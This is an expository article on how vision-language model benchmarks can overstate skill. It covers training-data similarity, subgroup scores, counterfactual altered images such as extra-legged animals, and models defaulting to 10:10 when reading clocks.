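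Newer benchmarks can at least partly avoid the problem. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored 34 to 61 points lower on the benchmark's basic questions when the image was removed. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a text-only model scored 23.8%, about the same as guessing among four options. A near-chance score alone doesn't rule out patterns that a model could learn. The text-only model in Brown's audit also began near chance on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, at 25.5%, and reached 39.1% after training.

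A blind test can miss a skew in the pictures themselves, such as a black dial on every clock at 4:35, because removing the picture also removes the clue. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports an example from a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Its makers had created the unanswerable questions by masking part of the picture, and a simple classifier could separate the two kinds perfectly from the images alone.

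### Similar pictures in the training data

A web-trained model may already have been trained on the kinds of pictures that a test treats as unfamiliar. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so researchers use ImageNet-Sketch, which shows the same classes as sketches, and ImageNet-R, which shows them in paintings and other artistic forms, to test how well a model handles a new style. CLIP does much better on both than models trained on ImageNet, but the web is full of sketches, so that style isn't new to CLIP.

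In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) confirmed that similar training pictures go with higher accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in the training set, but only 35% of those without a close match. They then removed 8.3 million pictures from a training set of about 200 million, so that no remaining picture was closer to a test sketch than ImageNet's closest picture was. A model trained on the remaining pictures scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% with the full set. An ImageNet-trained model with similar accuracy on photographs would score only about 14% on the sketches, so near-copies could explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

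However, removing close matches to the test sketches had left millions of other sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, went further and tried to remove the style altogether. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from drawings and other artistic images, and collected 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs. They then trained CLIP models on datasets of this size and tested them on cleaned test sets:

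| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and other artistic images |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Same size, 16 million of them artistic | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without having trained on a sketch of the same dog in the same pose, but it seems to need training data with plenty of sketches of one thing or another.

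Training on other styles can partly make up for a missing one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained smaller CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images. A model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%.

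Adding training sketches of some classes lowered accuracy on sketches of the others from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen sketched, and so tended to guess those classes when shown a sketch. When they replaced those training sketches with sketches of classes that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

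Similarity to the training pictures predicts accuracy less well once a model has been fine-tuned. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined CLIP models that had been fine-tuned on some styles and tested on another. A test picture's similarity to its nearest training picture predicted accuracy only loosely. How well CLIP had matched the picture with its correct label before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. Accuracy was almost zero for the worst-matched pictures and nearly perfect for the best-matched. This suggests a limit to what fine-tuning can fix, but it explains less than it seems to, because a good match with the correct label is most of what CLIP needs to classify a picture correctly.

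Two other studies found that models do worse on unfamiliar material. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets that were less like ImageNet. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), researchers built vision-language models by joining image and language models that had both already learned concepts such as zebras. If the image-text pairs used to join them contained no zebras, the combined model failed to detect zebras. A benchmark that covers only the concepts in those pairs would not reveal this failure.

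### Scores for separate groups

Developers can make a skewed test more informative by reporting a *subgroup score*, which is the accuracy on one kind of picture. Here is one way in which the 86% model's results could break down on 1,000 clocks:

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| On the hour or half-hour | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All other times | 100 | 10 | 10% |

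A *macro-averaged score* gives each group equal weight, however many pictures it has, so here it is $(100 + 50 + 10)/3$, or about 53%. Kempf and colleagues averaged across object classes in this way, calling the result "balanced accuracy", so that common classes would not dominate their results. The *worst-group score* is the lowest subgroup score, here 10%.

Both scores depend on the choice of groups. If the last two rows were a single group, the macro-average would be 65% and the worst-group score 30%. The program that always answers 10:10 gets a macro-average of 50% with two groups, 33% with three, and 0.14% with a group for each time. Yuan and colleagues report an average across all questions and another across seven areas of ability. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the two were close, at 68.0% and 66.8%, but its scores for the separate areas ranged from 82.3% on diagrams and text to 40.4% on visual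 logic. Grouping by area is useful for comparing skills, but it would not reveal a surplus of questions within an area whose answer is 10:10.

Worst-group scores are also unreliable when groups are small. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting each picture right, and a test has 20 groups of five pictures. The chance of getting all five wrong in a given group is 17%, so the chance that at least one group scores zero is about 97%. The worst-group score would then be zero, even though the model is equally good at every group.

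For clocks, the correct answer shows which group a picture belongs to. Grouping pictures by a side feature, such as the colour of the dial, requires extra labels, and people can only label features they have thought of.

### When a skewed test is the right one

One can argue that a balanced test is misleading if 80% of the clocks a model will be shown read 10:10. Such a test gives 4:35 as much weight as 10:10, although hardly anyone would show the model a clock at 4:35. A test in which 80% of the clocks read 10:10 would give the best estimate of how often the model will be right.

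The objection is correct under certain conditions, which a formula makes clear. Let $u_c$ be the share of configuration $c$ in actual use and $k_c$ the cost of getting it wrong. The average cost per picture is

$$\sum_c u_c\,k_c\,(1-a_c).$$

If each kind of image makes up the same share in use as in the test, and every mistake costs the same amount $k$, the average cost per image is $k(1-S)$, where $S$ is the test score. The model with the highest score on the skewed test is then the best one to use, even if it relies on a default. For instance, a company that sorts advertising photographs may reasonably care only about its total number of errors.

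Mistakes on rare cases often do more harm, though. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung. Program A labels every X-ray normal, so it scores 99% but misses all ten. Program B finds nine of the ten but raises 50 false alarms, so it makes 51 mistakes and scores 94.9%. Program B is the better choice if missing a collapsed lung is worse than about six false alarms (50 ÷ 9), which it surely is.

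Matching a model's default to the real frequencies is also difficult. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that they hadn't supplied, it named diseases more often than it said "normal" or declined to give a diagnosis. Its answers included heart attacks and skin cancers that would need urgent attention. Whatever the cause, these answers don't resemble what an ordinary clinic would see.

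The questions people ask are also a skewed sample of the world. Someone who asks a program what colour a banana is may want to know whether it is ripe, so green and brown bananas will come up more often in questions than in photographs. People who ask a program the time are seldom looking at a watch advertisement, where the hands are usually set to about 10:10.

The mix of clocks a model is used on can also change after the test. If the share showing 10:10 falls from 80% to 50%, the accuracy of the model that scored 86% drops to 65%. On station clocks, its accuracy is about 30%.

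Finally, the objection is about how useful a model is for a particular job, but people often read a benchmark score as evidence of a skill. A score of 86% can accurately predict how a model will do on a shop's photographs and still be poor evidence that it can read a clock. Developers can serve both purposes by testing enough pictures of each configuration and publishing the accuracy for each. A shop or a railway company could then weight those figures by how often it expects to see each configuration. Researchers can also alter a picture so that the default answer becomes wrong.

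## Altered images as a test of real skill

A model that has learned rabbits have two ears can answer "two" for any ordinary photograph of a rabbit without examining the ears. If someone edits the photograph to give the rabbit four ears, that answer becomes wrong. Researchers call a picture altered in this way, so that the true answer differs from the usual one, a *counterfactual image*.

To test directly whether a model's apparent competence is real, researchers keep the task and question the same, change only whether the configuration shown is common or unusual, and compare the model's accuracy on the two sets of pictures.

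Suppose that a model counts the ears in a share $r$ of the pictures and answers "two" for the rest. It gets every ordinary rabbit right, because the default is also correct. On altered rabbits it is right only when it counts, so

$$A_{\text{usual}} - A_{\text{altered}} = 1 - r.$$

The drop equals the share of answers that the model gave by default. The score on the altered pictures is simply $r$.

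The comparison is fair only if the altered pictures are no harder in other ways. They should be as sharp and realistic as the ordinary ones, and ideally each should match an ordinary picture in everything except the altered part. That part must be visible, so an added fifth leg can't be hidden behind the other four. People should answer the same questions, because a picture that also confuses them is probably ambiguous. Subtracting the drop in human accuracy from the drop in the model's accuracy then roughly corrects for any extra difficulty.

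### Familiar objects in unusual positions

Looser versions of this test predate today's vision-language models. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues used three-dimensional computer models to show familiar objects in random poses. The image classifiers they tested recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in about 97% of possible poses. Some poses hide the features that identify an object, so not all of these errors are surprising.

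In the same year, Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs made only for testing. They asked people to photograph household objects at home, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. But the two sets differ in several ways, including how cluttered the pictures are. Ali Borji later recovered part of the lost accuracy by cropping the photographs to the object.

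Both gaps have narrowed. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP and an older classifier, ResNet-101, each scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 only 32.6%. In 2022, Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny tested 38 networks on objects in unusual poses and found an average drop of 29.5%, but a drop of only 14.5% for the best network, which was trained on 300 million pictures. Two years later, Netta Ollikka and colleagues found that most leading models still did badly on unusual poses, but Gemini 1.5 did very well. A large drop in one generation of models can therefore mostly disappear in a later one.

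### Why a score can drop

A model may miscount the legs of a five-legged dog because it can't make out or count them. It may also detect the fifth leg but still answer "four". Or the strange picture may make it do badly on any question about that dog.

If a model says that a five-legged animal has four legs, that does not prove it ignored the image, though researchers often treat such errors as proof. By Bayes' rule, a model that sees the legs only vaguely should also fall back on the usual number. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know how well the model counts things that have no usual number, or whether the extra leg shows up in its internal signals.

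A model that fails because an altered image looks strange should make scattered errors. It should also do worse on questions about unaltered parts of the animal, such as its ears.

### Rabbits with four ears

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) has the most closely matched pictures. The team had an image generator, Nano Banana, draw an ordinary picture and then change the number of one feature while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. The altered pictures include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. Team members checked every pair and regenerated the ones that failed. The final set has 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, mostly with small counts, because models are least likely to miscount those.

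Fourteen open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four numbers for each picture. The options always included the usual count and the altered one. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main test.

| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% | 1.4 |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 42.1 |
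| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% | 49.4 |

After subtracting the human drop, the average model's drop is 40.7 points. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures but fell behind two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), on altered ones, so anyone choosing among the three by their ordinary scores would have picked the weakest counter.

The human figures somewhat overstate individual accuracy. Each answer is the majority view of 25 people who had already passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered. If each person had only a 70% chance of being right, and they erred independently, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. But the comparison depends mainly on the altered parts being visible and the correct count being clear, and the human score of 97.5% is good evidence of both.

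On the altered pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave another wrong number. So 77% of the errors matched the usual count, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. The multiple-choice format didn't cause this pattern. When the models had to supply the number themselves, their accuracy fell from 90.9% on the original pictures to 46.8% on the altered ones, where 39.3% of their answers gave the usual count.

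These figures also suggest that strangeness alone is a minor cause of the errors. The rate of other wrong answers, 11.4%, is only slightly higher than the 8.4% error rate on ordinary pictures. If the animals' odd appearance were a major cause, other wrong answers should have increased much more.

Missing parts led to more errors than extra ones. The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed and 22–36% of those with a part added. This may be partly because the models overapply an assumption that is sensible for ordinary photographs. When a photograph shows only three of a dog's legs, the fourth is usually hidden, but a fifth leg has no ordinary explanation.

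Accuracy also varied by subject, from 20% on bugs to 82% on housing. The expectation that an insect has six legs is firmer than the expectation that a cottage has one chimney, and the models gave the usual count for 73% of the altered bugs but only 9% of the altered houses. However, counting is also harder in the bug images. Accuracy fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, so expectations don't fully explain the gap between bugs and houses.

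### Logos, flags and chessboards

An earlier test produced much lower scores. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures in seven domains and tested five models that were leading at the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five identified every subject and gave the right count. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers were those that would be right for the usual version of the picture.

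| Domain | Alteration | Accuracy | Usual answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed number of stripes, circles or similar parts | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
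| Optical illusions | Half altered to reverse the true answer | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The 17.05% average includes the illusions, which are yes/no questions that a model can get half right by guessing. Without them, the average is 11.4%.

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that the models could count. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model can answer "19" from general knowledge. Counting 18 or 20 thin lines is hard, and 19 is a sensible guess for a model that can't do it. The failures on game boards therefore reflect both a strong expectation and poor counting. Small details probably lowered accuracy too, since it was 17.6% on shoe logos but only 0.4% on car badges, which take up far less of the picture.

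Vo and colleagues made the patterned grids from scratch, so the models could not have learned from the web how many dots belonged in each cell. Yet 56% of the wrong answers gave the number that would have fitted the surrounding pattern. A model can therefore take a default from the rest of the picture rather than directly from skewed training data.

Even for animals and flags, the expectation may come from text. Encyclopaedias and children's books state how many legs a dog has, and the language part of a model learns from them. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above the picture, average accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Putting the name in the question lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 28 points on chess pieces but did not change it on animals, which the model presumably recognised anyway. Such recognition would also explain why Alzahrani and colleagues saw almost no change when they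 replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal". Neither experiment separates what the models learned from text from what they learned from pictures.

### Hiding the subject

If recognising the subject triggers the usual answer, hiding the subject should improve accuracy. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, which for an animal meant cropping the picture to its legs. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Roughly half of that fall went to right answers and half to other wrong ones, so the models often miscounted even when they didn't give the usual answer.

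Cropping can also make the relevant parts easier to see, so the 21 points are not all due to weaker recognition. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the picture the same size and blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. But a sharp, feathered wing still shows that the animal is a bird, so the blurring may have hidden too little. The effect of recognition on these models could therefore be larger than 4.3 points, but neither experiment can establish by how much.

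### Whether the models register the altered part

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have some of the information they need but underuse it. Their evidence comes from *attention*, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it produces an answer. Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35.2% more attention to the parts it had to count when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%.

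That could mean only that both attention and accuracy are higher on easy pictures, so the team also increased the attention that the fourteen open models gave to the relevant parts, without adding anything to the picture. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average, so at least some of the missing information was already there. But the gain is small beside a drop of 42 points, and it is a best case, because the researchers tried twelve settings for each model and reported the most successful.

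Vo and colleagues have more striking evidence from a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones:

| What gave the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
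| The full model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a simple classifier could find the difference in its last layer. Vo and colleagues take this to mean that the image encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with what it has memorised.

There are two reasons to be cautious. First, only the five-legged animals had been through an extra round of editing. Ramos and colleagues found that image encoders capture traces of how a file was processed, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise edited pictures. The second and bigger reason is that the model got only 65.5% of the rectangles right, although nobody expects a picture to contain four rectangles. It fails to use much of what its encoder captures even when there is no memorised answer to override, and with animals it may give the usual number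 of legs when this happens.

Hints are another way to test whether a model miscounts because it can't see the change or because it falls back on what it expects. Vo and colleagues showed two models labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then told them that the next one had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. This is weak evidence that it was counting, because every altered animal in the test had exactly one extra leg, so a model could simply add one to the usual number. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual count in 13.0% of its answers, down from 97.3%, but was right only 8.3% of the time. For o4-mini, at least, reliance on the usual count had hidden an inability to count the legs.

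The legs in the altered images are clear enough to count. Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to point at each thing it counts, got 74.4% of the altered animals right. In a separate experiment with 78 people, those who saw each picture for two seconds got 93.8% of the altered animals right. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second got 50% right and gave the usual number about a third of the time, which shows that people also rely on what they expect when they have little time to look.

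### Warnings and longer reasoning

When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures were altered and asked them to count only what was visible, the average score on altered pictures rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. Misunderstanding the question therefore can't explain most of the failures. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points, though each result comes from a single run.

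On the subset of questions that Vo and colleagues analysed, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined as it got longer still. They describe the decline as overthinking. It could equally be that models reason longest about the hardest pictures, in which case the difficulty explains both the long reasoning and the errors, and shortening the reasoning would not help. An experiment that assigned different reasoning lengths to the same question would settle this.

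Some models often answered without using the reasoning or tools available to them. The o3 model used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions. When o4-mini could zoom in and crop images with code, it did so on only 29.7% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose by just 1.9 points. It scored 51.6% on the questions where it used these tools, but it chose when to use them, so that score doesn't isolate their effect. It used the tools fairly often on animal questions but got only 8.3% of those cases right.

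### Scores of newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30.7% when Vo and colleagues added it to their test, and most of its advantage came from chess pieces. Results from 2026 vary much more. ByteDance, which makes the Seed models, published the following scores in *Seed2.0*, and those for altered pictures and simple shapes also appear in the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026). CountBench tests ordinary counting, and the simple-shapes test includes questions such as whether two circles overlap.

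| Model | Vo and colleagues' altered pictures | CountBench | Simple shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 90.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.2 High | 28.0 | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro High | 50.6 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 58.4 | 95.5 | 93.1 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 95.5 | 98.6 |

These models score within 7 points of each other on ordinary counting, but their scores span 56 points on altered pictures. The pictures in the two tests aren't matched, so the difference between the columns doesn't cleanly measure apparent competence. Still, the ordinary test clearly doesn't measure something that separates these models.

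Some of the errors on altered pictures may come from weak basic vision. The two models with the lowest scores on altered pictures also did worst on simple shapes, where there is no well-known answer to fall back on. But Gemini 3 Pro and Seed2.0 Pro scored almost the same on shapes and 27 points apart on altered pictures, so something else matters too.

By the end of April 2026, ByteDance was listing scores of 80.6 for an upgraded Seed2.0 Lite, 73.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.8 for GPT-5.4 High. The company's own models lead both lists, and it doesn't explain how it scored the test, so small differences from the 2025 figures mean little. But the improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16.0% is too large for scoring details alone to explain.

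A high score on this test is also easier to get than it was in 2025, because the pictures are public and many of the alterations follow a rule, such as adding one leg. A developer who trained a model on similar pictures could teach it to replace one default answer, the usual count, with another, the usual count plus one. The new default would be right for every animal in the set but wrong for nearly every animal outside it.

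*CounterCount* is harder to beat in this way because its changes vary more in size and direction, and it includes the ordinary picture as a check. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026, still did worse on its altered pictures than the best open models. But they were answering without reasoning, so their scores don't show how well they could do with it. By mid-2026, the problem had shrunk considerably for at least some models, but it had not gone away.

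### Do unnatural pictures matter?

One could argue that when a model miscounts the ears in a picture deliberately altered to show a four-eared rabbit, this is no evidence of a problem in ordinary use. Nobody needs a program for that task, and a model that assumes two ears will be right about practically every rabbit it is shown.

As with the skewed test of clocks, the score on altered pictures is better evidence of skill than the ordinary score, which better predicts everyday accuracy. Sonnet 5 scored 47.5% on the altered pictures, which suggests that, when it answers without reasoning, it counts about half the time and relies on general knowledge for most of the rest.

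Whether a model counts what is in an image or just reports the usual number matters most when someone is checking for something unusual. Someone who photographs a wheel to check for a missing bolt already knows how many bolts it should have, so a program that reports the usual number adds nothing. The models in *CounterCount* reported the usual count most often when parts were missing. That doesn't tell us how often a purpose-built inspection program would fail, since its makers would presumably train it on damaged wheels.

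Unusual pictures don't have to be unnatural, either, as the ObjectNet photographs show.

The objection has some merit when applied to the pictures themselves. All the pairs in *CounterCount* are synthetic, and an image generator may leave marks that affect a model but not a person. Alzahrani and colleagues point out that natural pairs differing only in one count are extremely hard to find. For some subjects, people could make such pairs by hand, for example by photographing a toy car, gluing on two more wheels, and photographing it again from the same spot.

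## Does skewed data explain why models misread clocks?

Vision-language models often misread clocks, and the usual explanation is that they learned from web pictures in which most clocks show about 10:10. This explanation depends on three claims that researchers can check separately: most clocks in web pictures show about 10:10, models lean towards 10:10 when they get the time wrong, and training on evenly spread times reduces the errors. Models could also fail for reasons that have little to do with the times in their training pictures, such as having seen too few styles of clock or being bad at judging where any pointer points.

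### What reading a clock involves

To read a clock, a person or a model has to find the dial, work out which way up it is, tell the hour hand from the minute hand, judge where each one points and convert the two directions into a time. With angles in degrees clockwise from twelve, the conversion is

$$m = \frac{\theta_{\text{minute}}}{6}, \qquad h = \frac{\theta_{\text{hour}} - m/2}{30},$$

because the minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute and the hour hand only half a degree. At 7:45 the minute hand is at 270 degrees, which gives 45 minutes. The hour hand is at 232.5 degrees, and $(232.5 - 22.5)/30 = 7$. A reader who skipped the subtraction and took the nearest numeral would answer 8:45, since the hour hand is already three-quarters of the way from 7 to 8.

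The size of an error is a clue to which step failed. Misjudging the minute hand by 6 degrees costs one minute, and choosing the wrong numeral for the hour costs a whole hour. Swapping the hands at 3:00 gives 12:15, which is two and three-quarter hours out. (A careful reader could catch that mistake, because at a real 12:15 the hour hand would be 7.5 degrees past the 12.)

Random guesses would be off by three hours on average, since their errors on a twelve-hour dial would be spread evenly between zero and six hours. A model that always answered 10:10 would do equally badly if the times on the test clocks were spread evenly around the dial.

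### Scores since 2025

In *Lost in Time*, Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) tested seven models on 62 clocks in six styles, including black dials, Roman numerals and arrow-shaped hands. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the time exactly, including the seconds when there was a second hand. Gemini 2.0 did best with 14 correct answers (22.6%), GPT-4o got five, and Qwen2-VL-7B got none. Gemini's average error was 1 hour 48 minutes. The three open models were off by an average of 3 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes, no better than guessing.

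The technologist Alek Safar released a larger test, ClockBench, in September 2025. It has 180 clocks and four questions about each. A model must first determine whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, report everything it shows, which can include the seconds, date and day of the week. The other three questions involve adding or subtracting time, rotating a hand, and converting the time to another time zone. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar keeps the full set private so that it doesn't end up in training data.

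When the test came out, the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and five people averaged 89.1%. The people's median error was three minutes, and the best model's was an hour. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a top score of 50.6% in March 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7%, against 90.7% for people, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). With only 180 clocks, a score of 66.7% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, but the rise is far larger.

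The low early scores partly reflect a strict test. GPT-4o had earlier scored 54.8% on a Chinese set of dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges, according to The Decoder.

Newer models may do better still. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the two AI readers in Cazzaniga's main study, agreed within fairly loose limits on nearly all the dials. That doesn't prove their readings were accurate, but two models that often misread plain dials would be unlikely to agree so often.

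Scores also differ widely between models of similar general ability. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led a popular ranking based on human votes, yet in Stanford HAI's chart it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly. On ClockBench's leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in a version that reasons at length before answering. Two versions of one model usually share most of their early training, including the web pictures. If these two did, the times shown in those pictures can't explain the 25-point gap.

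### Are most web clocks set to 10:10?

Probably, at least for watches, although nobody has published a count for a large training set.

An exact count of the times shown in clock photographs would not fully explain why models misread clocks. Captions seldom give the time on a dial, so even a million photographs with evenly spread times might teach a model very little about reading a clock. The shortage of labelled times could therefore matter more than the surplus of 10:10. Safar's own guesses, as Popular Science relates them, are closer to this explanation. Safar suggests that the training data may contain too few clocks of any kind and that clocks are hard to describe accurately in words.

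### Do wrong answers lean towards 10:10?

Skewed data clearly explains some models' answers. Saxena and colleagues found that some models favoured a single "default" time, and published the answers to six sample clocks. None of the six showed 10:10, but Qwen2-VL-7B gave that time for five of them, usually as 10:10:10. For a clock at 12:53, four of the seven models answered 10:10 and a fifth answered 10:09. However, six selected examples can't show how common such default answers are.

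MeasureBench, which tests how well models read clocks, pressure gauges, rulers, water meters and other instruments, provides a much better measurement. For *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), Lin, Liu and colleagues collected 1,272 real pictures from Google's image search, team members and a commercial supplier. One annotator read each instrument, a second checked the reading and a third settled disagreements. The team also wrote programs that drew 1,170 artificial pictures with random readings.

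The clocks make a good test of the default because the team deliberately left 10:10 out of the real pictures and sampled the artificial clocks' times evenly. A model that answered 10:10 would almost always be wrong. The published percentages imply 118 real clocks and 270 artificial ones. This table shows how often some of the models answered 10:10, along with their accuracy on all the real instruments with dials:

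| Model | 10:10 answers, real clocks | 10:10 answers, artificial clocks | Accuracy, all real dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.88% | 50.74% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29.66% | 7.78% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.27% | 16.30% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.73% | 15.56% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 20.34% | 6.30% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.86% | 3.33% | 31.5% |
| Grok 4 | 3.39% | 4.81% | 6.5% |
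| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00% | 1.85% | 8.2% |

If models chose times at random, they would answer 10:10 about once in 720 tries, or 0.14% of the time. Nearly every model in the study gave that answer far more often, which shows a bias toward 10:10. The count doesn't include nearby times such as 10:09, which may also reflect the bias.

Most of the models answered 10:10 more often for real clocks than for artificial ones. A default learned from photographs would probably be stronger for pictures that look like those photographs. Poor visibility doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5 read real dials almost twice as accurately as artificial ones (18.3% against 9.7%). Some of the 10:10 answers may have been near misses, if the real set still contained watches showing 10:08 or 10:09. But that can't explain why Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 10:10 for half of the artificial clocks.

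The lean accounts for only part of most models' errors, though. GPT-5 answered 10:10 for 24 of the 118 real clocks. If it read clocks as well as it read dials in general, it got about 22 right, which leaves roughly 72 with some other wrong time. On that rough estimate, the default makes up a quarter of its errors. (In Cazzaniga's study of *drawn* clocks, it was 44% of the wrong or unreadable dials from current models.)

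Defaulting to 10:10 less often isn't associated with reading clocks more accurately, either. Llama 4 Scout never answered 10:10 for a real clock, but it read fewer than one dial in ten correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro defaulted to 10:10 more often than Scout or Grok 4, yet it read dials by far the most accurately.

In the Qwen2.5 models, the tendency to answer 10:10 is even more clearly separate from the ability to read a clock. The 7B, 32B and 72B versions, with roughly 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, have image encoders of the same size but increasingly large language models. They answered 10:10 for 24%, 21% and 73% of the real clocks, and their accuracy on real dials was 13.8%, 9.0% and 12.2%. The 72B model therefore gave the default answer about three times as often as the 7B model but read nearly as well. Lin and colleagues suspect that the larger language model has stronger biases of its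 own, which can come from text as well as pictures. The results fit the idea that a skew mostly determines *which* wrong answer a model gives when it fails to read the hands.

Saxena and colleagues' set included one clock for each hour from 1:00 to 12:00. All seven models misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, but only one misread 12:00 and three misread 6:00. A surplus of clocks showing 10:10 wouldn't by itself predict this pattern. Clocks showing 12:00 may be common in pictures, or two hands pointing straight up may be easy to recognise. With only one clock for each hour, chance could also explain much of the pattern.

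### Does training on evenly spread times correct the errors?

Lin and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They generated 3,900 new pictures, 100 for each of the 39 instrument designs in their artificial set, again with random readings. (Nine of the designs appear to be clocks, which would mean about 900 clock pictures.) They then trained copies of the model on the new pictures in different ways.

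One copy went through reinforcement learning. For each picture, the model wrote eight answers, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned 0.9 points if its value and unit were right and 0.1 for following the required format. Two other copies went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. One learned from the correct readings alone, and the other from the readings plus step-by-step explanations written by GPT-5.2.

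| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy, real instruments | Accuracy, artificial instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6% | 10.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 12.5% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuning on explanations and answers | 8.8% | 21.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the share of clocks for which the model answered 10:10 fell from 23.73% to 3.39% on real clocks (from 28 clocks to 4) and from 15.56% to 1.11% on artificial ones. The model also scored slightly higher on a general benchmark of expert knowledge, which suggests the training hadn't weakened its other abilities.

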